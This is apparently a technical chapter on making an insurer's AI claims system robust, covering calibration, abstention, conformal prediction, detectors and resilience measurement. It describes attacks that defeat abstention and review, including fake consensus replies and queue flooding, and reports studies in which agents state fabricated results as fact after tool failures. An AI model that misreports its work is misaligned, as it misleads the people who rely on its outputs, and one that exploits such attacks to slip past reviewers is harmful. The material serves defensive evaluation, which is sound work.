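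The proof considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, then output that prompt. It would need a fixed number of bits for the search and about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*. If the search takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits. But it would output *x*, which contradicts the proven statement that every program that does this is longer than a million bits. The checker can therefore never verify a proof of any such statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

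Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. This does not follow, because the unprovable statement is about how short a program for the prompt can be, and a guardrail can work without that information. The theorem applies even to the checker of a filter that blocks all prompts, or of a more useful one that accepts only 50 approved questions, yet neither filter lets a harmful prompt through. Vassilev also offers a version for prompts of limited length, but in one branch of that proof the statement about program length is false, so the failure to prove it reveals no weakness in a guardrail.

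Vassilev's practical point is stronger than his theorem. A filter for free text has to judge what the text means, and people can express the same intention in countless ways. Nasr and colleagues' results support this much better than the proof does. Vassilev notes that the theorem gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, and he recommends searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails continually.

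His list of guardrails also includes limits on actions, such as approval procedures and safety interlocks. These limits do not have to judge what a prompt means. The insurer's payment cap rejects a payment of 501 euros whatever the claim letter contains, and anyone can prove this from the code alone. Similar code can guarantee that the money goes only to the account on file and that each claim leads to at most one payment.

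Such a guarantee holds only if every payment must pass through this code and attackers cannot change the account on file. It also covers only properties that code can check, which do not include whether Marta's door was really scratched in a car park, so a false claim for 420 euros can still succeed.

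## Deciding when the system should not answer on its own

When a claim is doubtful, the system can decline to answer and pass the case to a reviewer. This is called abstention, and Owotogbe and colleagues list it among the robustness practices for systems already in use. Abstention requires an estimate of how likely the system's answer is to be wrong.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time:

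$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Suppose the claims system would approve 1,000 claims, and a later check finds out which of these payments are correct. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Average confidence | Claims | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 98% | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| 85–95% | 90% | 250 | 215 | 86% |
| 70–85% | 78% | 150 | 105 | 70% |
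| 50–70% | 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The system is well calibrated in the top group and overconfident in the others. The gap between confidence and accuracy averages 2.7 percentage points over all claims.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still not show the insurer which claims to check. This would happen if it gave every claim a confidence of 86.5%, its overall accuracy.

Developers often correct overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a number called the temperature, which they choose using labelled cases kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, a raw score of 3 becomes 1.5, and the final score falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Dividing doesn't change the ranking of the cases, so it can't help if wrong answers score higher than right ones.

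### The confidence that language models state

When an insurer asks its AI agent how confident it is, the reply is more generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out. The model learned to express certainty from the way people do, so its stated confidence is a poor guide to its error rate.

Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models are overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This is a problem when a system uses the model's confidence to decide whether to abstain, because the hard cases are the ones that should go to a reviewer.

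ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 leading models with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and honesty pays. If a model is right 70% of the time, a stated confidence of 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while 95% gives 0.27. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence. An insurer that picks the most accurate model may therefore get poor confidence estimates.

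Stated confidence can be much less reliable in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore send reviewers almost nothing. The spread of the model's probabilities for the next piece of text separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

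*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal values, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting those values brought the signal and the stated confidence closer together. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of components and improved calibration by changing how these worked.

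An insurer that rents its model can't make such changes, but it can check how often past answers with the same stated confidence were right. If only 80% of the agent's past answers on claims were right when it stated 95% confidence, the insurer should treat a stated 95% as 80%. It has to update these figures when the model or the claims change.

### Ensembles

A single score of 0.5 doesn't reveal whether the outcome is really a toss-up or the model lacks knowledge. An ensemble can help to separate these aleatoric and epistemic kinds of uncertainty. The insurer trains several classifiers on the same task, for example from different random starting values, and compares their scores. If *M* classifiers give the scores *p*₁ to *p*_M, with average p̄, then

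$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (p_m-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual classifiers' predictions, which estimates the aleatoric part. The second term measures how much those predictions differ, which estimates the epistemic part.

Suppose four classifiers all give a dented door a score of 0.5, because the frame behind it may or may not be bent. The total uncertainty of 0.25 is entirely aleatoric. For an electric van, they give scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The total is again 0.25, but only 0.09 of it is aleatoric. The other 0.16 comes from disagreement between the classifiers, which an inspection might resolve.

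Agreement among an ensemble's classifiers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because classifiers trained on the same photos can share a blind spot and all misclassify a van with high confidence. Ensembles also need several times as much computation as a single model and usually offer no formal guarantee, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) note in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*.

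### Choosing a threshold

A system with a confidence threshold answers only the cases where its confidence is above the threshold and leaves the rest to reviewers. A higher threshold reduces the system's errors but also its coverage, the share of cases it answers alone. The table below applies two thresholds to the 1,000 claims from the calibration example. It assumes that a review costs 15 euros, that reviewers get 4% of claims wrong and that each wrong decision costs 200 euros.

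| Threshold | Coverage | Errors by the system | Claims reviewed | Errors by reviewers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 135 | 0 | 0 | €27,000 |
| 85% | 75% | 45 | 250 | 10 | €14,750 |
| 95% | 50% | 10 | 500 | 20 | €13,500 |

The higher threshold is slightly cheaper. If reviewers instead get 10% of claims wrong, the costs are 17,750 euros for the 85% threshold and 19,500 for the 95% one, so the lower threshold wins. In general, reviewing a group of claims is worthwhile if

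$$(e_{\text{system}} - e_{\text{reviewer}}) \times \text{cost of an error} > \text{cost of a review}$$

where *e* stands for the error rate on that group. For claims with a confidence between 85% and 95%, the system's error rate is 14%. Reviewers with an error rate of 4% prevent 25 errors among these 250 claims, at a cost of 150 euros each. Sending them the most confident 500 claims as well would do harm, because the system gets only 10 of these wrong and the reviewers would get 20 wrong.

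The insurer has to measure the reviewers' error rate on the claims they receive, because those are harder than average. Reviewers may also be inclined to accept the system's suggestion. The insurer can measure both effects by giving a sample of claims to a second reviewer who doesn't see the suggestion.

### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which works with any classifier.

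Suppose the insurer's classifier sorts photos into "minor", "severe" and "unusable", and the insurer accepts that 10% of the sets will miss the true category. It sets aside 999 labelled calibration photos that played no part in training. Each one gets a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true category. A high score means that the photo fits the classifier's prediction badly. The insurer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 900th as the cut-off. With *n* calibration cases and an error allowance α, the position of the cut-off is

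$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that gives 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.

The proof only requires counting. The new photo's score for its true category brings the number of scores to 1,000. If the photos are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, leaving ties aside. It has a 90% chance of ranking 900 or lower, which is exactly when it is at or below the cut-off. The insurer does not know the true category, so it calculates a score for all three and keeps each category whose score does not exceed the cut-off. The resulting set therefore includes the true category 90% of the time.

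If the cut-off is 0.65, the set contains every category with a probability of at least 0.35. A photo with 0.90 for "minor" gets a set with one answer, and the system can act on it. A photo with 0.50 for "minor" and 0.42 for "severe" gets a set with both answers and goes to a reviewer. The set may also help the reviewer. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) cites a study in which such sets made people's decisions faster and more accurate.

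The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which produces larger sets. But it holds only on average over all photos. If 95% of photos show petrol cars and 5% show electric vans, the sets can meet the 90% target while containing the true category for 92% of the cars and only 52% of the vans.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among the claims that the system handles alone. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain all three categories and 600 contain only one. The sets with all three always include the correct category, so all 100 permitted errors may fall among the 600 single answers, making about 17% of them wrong. An insurer that acts on single answers should measure their error rate separately.

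### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Drift breaks exchangeability. Suppose 10% of the calibration photos show cars at night. With the cut-off of 0.65, the sets miss the true category for 5% of daylight photos and 55% of night photos, or 10% overall. If the share of night photos rises to half in winter, the sets miss the true category 30% of the time.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for such a change by counting some calibration photos more than others. Night photos have risen from 10% to 50% of all photos, so each one in the calibration set gets a weight of 5. Daylight photos have fallen from 90% to 50%, so each gets a weight of about 0.56. The insurer raises the cut-off until the calibration photos at or below it hold 90% of the total weight, a total that includes the new photo's weight. This restores the guarantee but makes the sets larger. It also makes the cut-off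 less precise, because the 999 weighted photos provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

Weighting works only if the insurer knows the new mix and the same photo still has the same chance of each label. It can't help with hail dents that don't appear in any calibration photo, or with a new repair rule that changes the right answers.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that an attack also breaks exchangeability, because altered photos no longer come from the same source as the clean calibration photos. In Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's experiment on CIFAR-10, very small changes to the photos reduced the share of sets containing the true category from 90% to almost zero. Weighting does not fix this, because the attacker chooses a different change for each photo.

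Robust conformal prediction allows for the worst change within a budget ε. Massena and colleagues use a network for which such a change can move a nonconformity score *s* by at most *L*ε, where *L* is a Lipschitz constant. If *q* is the cut-off, the set for a possibly altered photo x̃ is

$$\{\, y : s(\tilde x, y) - L\varepsilon \le q \,\}$$

For the original photo, the true category's score is at most *q* in 90% of cases. An attack can raise it to at most *q* + *L*ε, and subtracting *L*ε from the score cancels that increase. With *q* = 0.65 and *L*ε = 0.1, the probability a category needs to be in the set falls from 0.35 to 0.25. A photo with 0.60 for "minor" and 0.30 for "severe", which used to get a single answer, now goes to a reviewer because both categories are in the set.

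Zargarbashi and colleagues instead use random noise, which works with any classifier, adding it once to each calibration photo and once to the new photo. Randomised smoothing bounds how far an attack can lower the chance that the set contains the true category, so they set a higher target rate from the start. With noise of σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the target on clean photos has to be about 96% to guarantee 90% under attack. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the sets grew quickly as the budget increased.

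| ℓ2 budget | Average number of categories in the set | Sets containing the true category, unaltered photos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.7 | 92.1% |
| 0.12 | 2.9 | 93.7% |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 96.6% |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 100% |

At a budget of 0.75, the sets always contain all ten categories, so the system would never answer alone. This is partly because the method has to aim for 99.7% at this budget, and about 205 calibration photos are too few to set such a precise cut-off.

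On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the method by Massena and colleagues gave sets of 111 categories on average for a budget of only 0.02. Another method, which uses 1,024 noisy copies per photo, returned all 1,000. The method by Zargarbashi and colleagues gave sets of only 14 categories on average for a budget of 0.06, but its guarantee is weaker because it is an average over the random noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee, and the same photo can get different sets on different runs. Even with this method, only 13.9% of the sets contained at most one category, so a system that acted only on single answers would leave at least 86% of the photos to people.

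### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can be confident about a photo unlike anything in its training data, so some systems check for unfamiliar inputs separately. *Conformal Robust Set Estimation* (2026) mentions two conformal approaches. One allows the set of answers to be empty if no category fits. The other calculates a p-value, the share of cases at least as unusual as the new one. For example, the insurer could measure how far each photo is from the most similar training photo. If 4 of the 999 calibration photos are at least as far away as the new photo, the p-value is (4 + 1)/1,000 = 0.005, counting the new photo itself. Flagging every photo with a p-value of 0.01 or less causes false alarms for at most 1% of familiar photos, but it doesn't guarantee catching any unfamiliar ones.

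No detector can guarantee this in general. For any detector,

$$P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{unfamiliar}) \le P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{familiar}) + d$$

where *d* is the total variation distance, which is 0 if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose photos of electric vans overlap 90% with photos of petrol vans, so *d* is 0.1. A detector with 1% false alarms then catches at most 11% of the electric vans, however much data its developers use. The insurer would do better to look up the number plate in the vehicle register.

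A detector can also miss inputs that don't overlap with the training data. Every useful detector accepts some range of inputs, and that range may include things its developers never considered. For instance, a detector that checks only colours and outlines accepts any strange photo with ordinary colours and outlines. Developers can therefore promise to catch unfamiliar inputs only if they state which kinds they expect.

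### Detecting altered inputs

In October 2026, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, presented a detector that provably flags every successful attack within an ℓ2 budget. It uses the margin between the two highest scores. If a network has Lipschitz constant *L*, a change of size ε can shift the difference between two scores by at most √2*L*ε. An attack has to use part of that shift to eliminate the original margin, and only the rest can create a margin for the wrong answer:

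$$M_{\text{altered}} \le \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon - M_{\text{original}}$$

The detector has no access to the original margin, but that margin is never negative, so it flags every photo whose margin is below √2*L*ε. This catches all successful attacks within the budget, but it also flags every clean photo near the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network with a known Lipschitz constant, it wrongly flagged 10.5% of clean photos for a budget of 0.1, 31.5% for 0.3 and 58.5% for 0.5. At those rates, an insurer would have to review 105 to 585 of every 1,000 genuine photos because of false alarms.

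Zhang and colleagues report far more false alarms, 59.0% at a budget of 0.3, for a detector that flags photos whose certified radius is smaller than the budget. But the radius is *M*/(√2*L*), so the two rules are mathematically the same if they use the same Lipschitz constant *L*. The difference in false alarms must therefore come from how the researchers calculated the radius or the margin *M*, and it isn't evidence that one rule is better.

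For ordinary networks, the useful Lipschitz constant is unknown, so the researchers estimate it near each photo. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the two versions of this detector flagged every successful attack in the main test, but the proof covered only 62% to 83% of them. Checking whether the proof covers a particular photo requires the unaltered original, which the insurer doesn't have. False alarms rose from about 15% at a budget of 0.05 to about 93% at 0.5. Adversarial training cut the 93% rate to about 32% for one version.

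The researchers also attacked the detector with an adaptive method that looks for wrong answers with large margins. On ImageNet, up to 2.8% of attempts fooled the classifier and escaped one version of the detector, and up to 0.9% escaped the other. None succeeded on CIFAR-10. These success rates are low, but a stronger attack might do better where the proof doesn't apply.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt detectors that seem much better than robust classifiers. Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that a detector robust to attacks of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to attacks half that size, although the conversion takes far too much computation to be practical.

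### How attackers can defeat abstention

An attacker can get past the reviewers by making the system confident in a wrong answer. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with invented replies from other agents, all giving the same wrong answer. The share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%.

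Averaging the four models' probabilities did not solve the problem, because all four had been given the same false replies. For this combined system, the share fell to 76% overall, but it fell from 87% to 47% on a group of questions where the system's predictions had been uncertain. An insurer that monitors only the average would miss most of that drop.

Hu and Su also tested a rule under which the system acts when a set contains one answer and passes larger sets to a person. The combined system acted on the wrong answer without involving anyone in 12% of the cases where false replies had turned its preferred answer from right to wrong. The rate was 71% for the largest single model they tested, which had 32 billion parameters. Lowering the error allowance from 10% to 5% cut the combined system's rate to 1.9%, but the share of all questions with false replies that it answered on its own also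 fell, from 9.2% to 2.6%.

A claim letter that quotes several invented experts might influence the insurer's agent in a similar way. The insurer can include such letters in its calibration data, and its coded payment checks should apply no matter how confident the agent is.

Attackers can also make the system uncertain about so many cases that reviewers can't keep up. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that enlarges prediction sets. On the mini-ImageNet photo collection, it increased the average set from 10.9 categories to 44.1 for a network trained with TRADES. The experiment did not involve reviewers, but the attack would give them more work if the system sent them every case with more than one answer in its set.

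Suppose the insurer's reviewers can handle 300 claims a day and normally receive 250. If an attacker adds 200 doubtful claims a day, the backlog grows by 150 daily and reaches 750 after five days. Reviewers who hurry to clear it will probably make more mistakes, which makes sending them claims less useful. The insurer can limit the number of open claims per customer and put suspicious groups of claims in a separate queue. Claims that exceed the reviewers' capacity should wait, because if the system paid them automatically, an attacker could get doubtful claims paid by filling the queue.

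## Measuring how far performance falls and how fast it returns

After a hailstorm, the insurer will want to know how many extra mistakes its claims system made and how long it took to recover. Robust accuracy under a fixed test shows neither, so engineers plot performance over time and measure the dip. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces such curves to work on infrastructure by Bruneau and colleagues in 2003. Most writers call the plot a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the vertical axis usually shows performance.

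The curve starts roughly level at the system's normal performance. A disturbance makes it drop, either at once, as when a memory chip fails, or gradually, as when customers switch to a new phone. It stays low until the system or its operators respond, and then climbs. It may level off below the old value, or above it if the operators used the failure to improve the system.

### Two classifiers over 30 days

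Suppose two classifiers normally get 95% of photos right. At the end of day 10, a phone update starts to distort customers' photos. Classifier A falls to 70%, stays there for four days, then recovers at a steady rate over the next five. Classifier B falls only to 85% but never recovers. The measurements below follow the 2023 review by Moskalenko and colleagues.

| Measurement | Meaning | Classifier A | Classifier B |
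|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | From the disturbance to the start of recovery | 4 days | Recovery never starts |
| Recovery time | From the start of recovery to the agreed level | 5 days | Never |
| Greatest drop | Normal performance minus the lowest value | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Rapidity | Greatest drop divided by recovery time | 0.05 per day | 0 |
| Total loss by day 30 | Area between normal and actual performance | 1.625 | 2.0 |
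| Integral index | Actual performance as a share of normal performance | 0.943 | 0.930 |

Classifier A loses 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 while its accuracy stays low and 0.25 × 5 / 2 = 0.625 while it recovers, for a total of 1.625. If the insurer receives 1,000 photos a day, that is 1,625 extra wrong answers. Classifier B loses 0.10 on each of 20 days, or 2,000 extra wrong answers.

The integral index combines depth and duration in one number:

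$$R = \frac{\int_0^T C(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T C_{\text{normal}}(t)\,dt}$$

Here *C*(*t*) is performance at time *t* and *T* is the length of the period. With daily figures, the integrals are sums. Normal performance over 30 days adds up to 30 × 0.95 = 28.5, so A scores (28.5 − 1.625) / 28.5 = 0.943 and B scores (28.5 − 2.0) / 28.5 = 0.930. If there are several disturbances, Moskalenko and colleagues average the ratio over all of them. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) still defines overall resilience as the same ratio of areas.

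### Problems with a single index

The index ranks A above B, but A misclassified 30% of photos on its worst days, while B never misclassified more than 15%. An insurer that can tolerate a slightly worse classifier but not four very bad days would prefer B. The insurer can avoid this problem by setting separate acceptance criteria, such as at least 80% accuracy every day and full recovery within two weeks. Neither classifier meets both, because A's accuracy falls too low and B doesn't fully recover in time.

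The ranking also depends on the chosen period. A's loss stops growing on day 19, while B's continues, and the two losses are equal about 16 days after the disturbance. If the insurer stops measuring on day 14, A scores 0.925 and B 0.970. If it measures for 90 days, A scores 0.981 and B 0.906. Once a system has recovered, a longer period raises its score because every normal day raises the average. Quiet days before the disturbance also raise the score, even for a system that doesn't recover. If the insurer adds 60 of them to the original 30 days, B scores 0.977. Moskalenko and colleagues suggest basing the period on the average time between disturbances, which at least prevents people from choosing it after seeing the results.

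The index gives every day equal weight, but the number of claims varies from day to day. Suppose the disturbance is a hailstorm that triples the number of photos to 3,000 a day for the first four days. A then makes 3,625 additional mistakes and B makes 2,800, although their indexes don't change. The index also doesn't reflect who is affected by the mistakes. If B's extra 100 errors per 1,000 photos were all on 200 photos taken at night, accuracy on those photos would drop from 95% to 45%, while accuracy on the rest wouldn't change.

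Measuring recovery time requires deciding what counts as recovered. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), which studies people who rely on an AI system whose quality changes, defines recovery as the first lasting return to a preset fraction of the starting level. Its chess experiment uses 90%, partly because only ten trials follow the change. A 90% threshold shortens A's measured recovery time from 5 days to 3.1. B settles at 89.5% of its normal accuracy, so it never recovers under a 90% threshold, but under an 89% threshold it would never have counted as down.

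The normal level can be uncertain too. If the classifier gets only 93% of photos right every winter, measuring a winter disturbance against a fixed baseline of 95% counts the seasonal drop as part of its effect. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), on software that manages congestion in power grids, compares each disturbed run with an undisturbed run in the same situation. This is easy in a simulator, but a live claims system has no undisturbed copy to compare with. Daily measurements also fluctuate by chance. If reviewers check 100 random claims a day and the true accuracy stays at 95%, the lowest daily result in 30 ordinary days will typically be about 90%.

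Even a well-measured curve describes only one event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that judging a system's general ability to cope requires many curves, such as those for different kinds of disturbance. A classifier may recover quickly from a faulty chip because the operator has a backup, but slowly from hail because nobody has labelled the photos.

### An early experiment on recovery

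In *Model and Training Method of the Resilient Image Classifier*, Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2022) exposed one classifier to faults, attacks and drift and measured its recovery, which few researchers did at the time. They used the small photos in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. If the classifier wasn't confident enough to answer "cat", it could answer "animal", and if it wasn't confident enough of that either, it declined to answer. They measured recovery in training steps of 128 images each and reported medians over 1,000 trials for faults and attacks.

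The fault tests flipped one random bit in each of a chosen share of the network's tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its parameters and intermediate results. The classifier then trained further on 128 images set aside for this training.

| Share of tensors with a flipped bit | CIFAR-10 accuracy with faults | Accuracy after recovery | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | | |
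| 10% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 12 |
| 30% | 85.2% | 97.1% | 32 |
| 60% | 53.2% | 85.1% | 81 |

The attacks searched for harmful changes without using gradients. When they could change every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photo by up to 3, accuracy fell to 76.2%, but 97.5% of the answers naming a given category were still right. Most of the drop came from the classifier declining to answer rather than answering wrongly. It needed 45 steps on altered photos, a tenth of them labelled, to regain 95% of its earlier performance. Those steps used up to 5,760 photos, and labelling 576 of them would take about two days for reviewers who can label 300 a day.

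To simulate drift, the researchers added new categories or swapped the labels of existing ones. The slowest recovery on CIFAR-10 took 95 steps, after a change involving three categories, compared with 2,800 for training from scratch. Across all the drift tests, training from scratch took between 29 and 74 times as many steps as recovery did.

The most useful comparison is between the standard network, which could also answer from its intermediate layers, and a version that used only the last layer. With faults in 30% of tensors, their accuracies were close, at 85.2% and 80.2%, but the standard network recovered in 25 steps and the other version took 151. Measuring only the drop in accuracy would not have revealed this sixfold difference in recovery.

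On CIFAR-10, the classifier did not regain 95% of its original accuracy, the standard the researchers applied to attacks and drift, when 40% or more of the tensors had faults. On CIFAR-100, it missed that standard only at 60%, the highest share they tested. Each test used only one kind of disturbance. The paper's clean accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 99.3% in the fault tests but 98.1% in the attack tests, so differences of about one percentage point mean little.

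### Recovery in language-model agents

Researchers now test agents by making their tools fail on purpose. The method comes from chaos engineering, which Netflix made popular by deliberately causing failures in its running systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic use of this approach for language-model agents.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected problem reports from 1,774 public software projects that connect agents to tools, and matched their test faults to the mix of failures they found. In 1,350 runs across two models, three agent programs and 25 tasks, the faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than the one with 20 billion, but both came from the same family, so the result may not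 hold for others. About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so the experiment mainly measured how agents cope without a tool, not how quickly they recover once it works again.

An agent's performance curve can also look healthy when its work is faulty. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases and compared every final answer with the correct one. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. Across 2,100 runs, the share of correct answers ranged from 18.9% for the weakest agent to 67.6% for the best. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact in 5.5% to 25.9% of runs. How they failed depended strongly on the type of fault.

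| What happened to the tool | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No result given |
|---|---|---|---|
| It returned part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| It returned malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| It timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| It denied permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

An insurer has to plot the share of claims that a later check finds its agent handled correctly. If it plots the share completed instead, wrong answers count as successes and the curve shows no dip. Kaynar and colleagues' figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

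Agents also differ in how much work they need to recover. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten methods of controlling a simulated household robot on 400 tasks. It gave each method a recovery score based on the additional planning, movement and risk after a disturbance, relative to the work that remained. Lower scores are better. Two methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed almost the same share of tasks, 56.3% and 55.8%, but Reflexion's recovery score was 4.8 times as high. The method with the lowest score completed only 38.5% of tasks, so a low score alone does not show that a method works well. Changing a robot controller to withstand more stress raised its recovery score from 36.7 to 99.6.

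Average recovery time is misleading if a system never recovers from some failures. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), agents that called the language model to decide what to do after each tool failure took 1 to 2.5 seconds to recover. A program with prepared alternatives took about 10 milliseconds when its developers had foreseen the failure. With unforeseen combinations of failures, it silently skipped steps and never recovered. Averaging only the successful recoveries would make that program look about a hundred times faster than the agents, so testers should also report the share of failures from which a system never recovers.

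The result also depends on when the clock starts. Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, divides recovery into detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it, but his formal definition starts the clock when the system detects the fault. If the insurer took three days to notice the drop in classifier A, that clock would show six days instead of nine. He also uses the standard formula for the long-run share of time in which a system works normally:

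$$\text{uptime} = \frac{\text{average time between faults}}{\text{average time between faults} + \text{average recovery time}}$$

In Or's simulation, faults came 6.73 seconds apart and the median recovery took 6.21 seconds. He concludes that the agents spent roughly 8% of their time on corrective action. But with the median recovery time in place of the average, his formula gives an uptime of only 52%, so the agents spent nearly half their time recovering.

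*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites measurements by Vogel and colleagues that reversed the conclusions of earlier published comparisons. In those measurements, a fault's effect depended on the software's settings, its workload, the timing and any earlier faults. A recovery time therefore means little without these details. Testers should also repeat a fault before the system has fully recovered from the last one.

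### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the insurer wants to claim that the integral index falls below 0.90 in at most a small share of disturbances. It can draw disturbances at random from a simulator and count how often the index does so. Let *p* be the true share of such failures and p̂ the share in *N* independent tests. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the tests make the system look better than it is by η or more:

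$$P(p - \hat p \ge \eta) \le e^{-2N\eta^2}$$

The insurer chooses a small probability δ that it is willing to accept and sets the right side equal to it. Taking logarithms gives −2*N*η² = ln δ, and therefore

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\eta^2}$$

With η = δ = 0.01, this is 4.605 / 0.0002, or about 23,000 tests. Halving η to 0.005 for greater precision raises the number to about 92,000, while halving δ for greater confidence raises it only to about 26,500. Moskalenko and colleagues describe a way to stop earlier in clear cases by first checking coarser ranges, which need fewer tests.

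Far fewer tests are enough if none of them fails. A system with a failure rate of 1% passes *N* tests in a row with probability 0.99ᴺ. For *N* = 299, this is just under 5%, so after 299 tests without a failure, the insurer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For 99% confidence, the insurer needs 459 tests without a failure. Hoeffding's formula requires so many more because it has to hold for any true failure rate, including rates near 50%, where chance has the largest effect.

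But a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74% chance of passing all 299 tests. If the system fails one test, the insurer must not keep repeating the full set until the system passes them all. It can decide beforehand to allow one failure, which raises the number of tests to 473.

The tests must also be independent, and each must cover a complete disturbance. A thousand photos from one hailstorm count as a single test of how the system handles hailstorms. Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs come from 30 tasks, so they are better evidence about those tasks than about new ones. If every test took the nine days that classifier A needed, running 299 in a row would take more than seven years. In practice, the insurer would have to run copies of the system on simulated disturbances, and its claim would then depend on how realistic the simulator is.

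### Why random tests do not cover an attacker

These numbers apply only when disturbances come from the same random distribution the tester sampled, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. If one in a thousand possible alterations to a photo fools the classifier, 299 random tests will probably find none. An attacker who finds one can use it on every claim, which makes the failure rate on those claims 100%.

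More random tests may not find the changes an attacker would choose. In the section on altered inputs, an attacker flips the linear classifier's answer by changing each number in the photo by 0.03. If each number instead moves up or down by 0.03 at random, another form of Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of flipping the answer is at most e^(−1,250), so no feasible number of random tests would find the harmful change. Attackers can also choose when to strike, for example while the reviewers are still clearing the backlog from a storm.

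The formula still works for a fixed attack if the testers draw the photos at random and run the same attack on each. In the insurer's test of 2,000 severe photos, the classifier got 90% right under a named attack. With δ = 0.05, the margin η is about 2.7 percentage points, so the result supports, with 95% confidence, a robust accuracy of at least 87.3% against that attack only. To support the required 90% against the same attack, the classifier would have needed to score about 92.7%.

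## Keeping a deployed system resilient

Suppose a software update makes a popular phone smooth out fine detail in photos. Some deep creases now look like shallow scratches, so the insurer's classifier more often rates severe damage as minor. Nobody has attacked the system, and no program reports an error. The insurer has to notice the change, limit the harm while it looks for the cause, and repair the classifier without training it on false data.

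### Monitoring inputs, outputs and outcomes

Monitoring the inputs gives the earliest warning. A program that measures the sharpness of each photo would detect a drop on the first day. But many changes in the inputs are harmless, so the program would also raise alarms about new phones whose photos the classifier scores well.

The outputs are closer to the decision. If the share of photos scored as severe falls, something relevant may have changed. But every score could still be correct, for example if a hailstorm brought many minor claims. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and leave the share unchanged.

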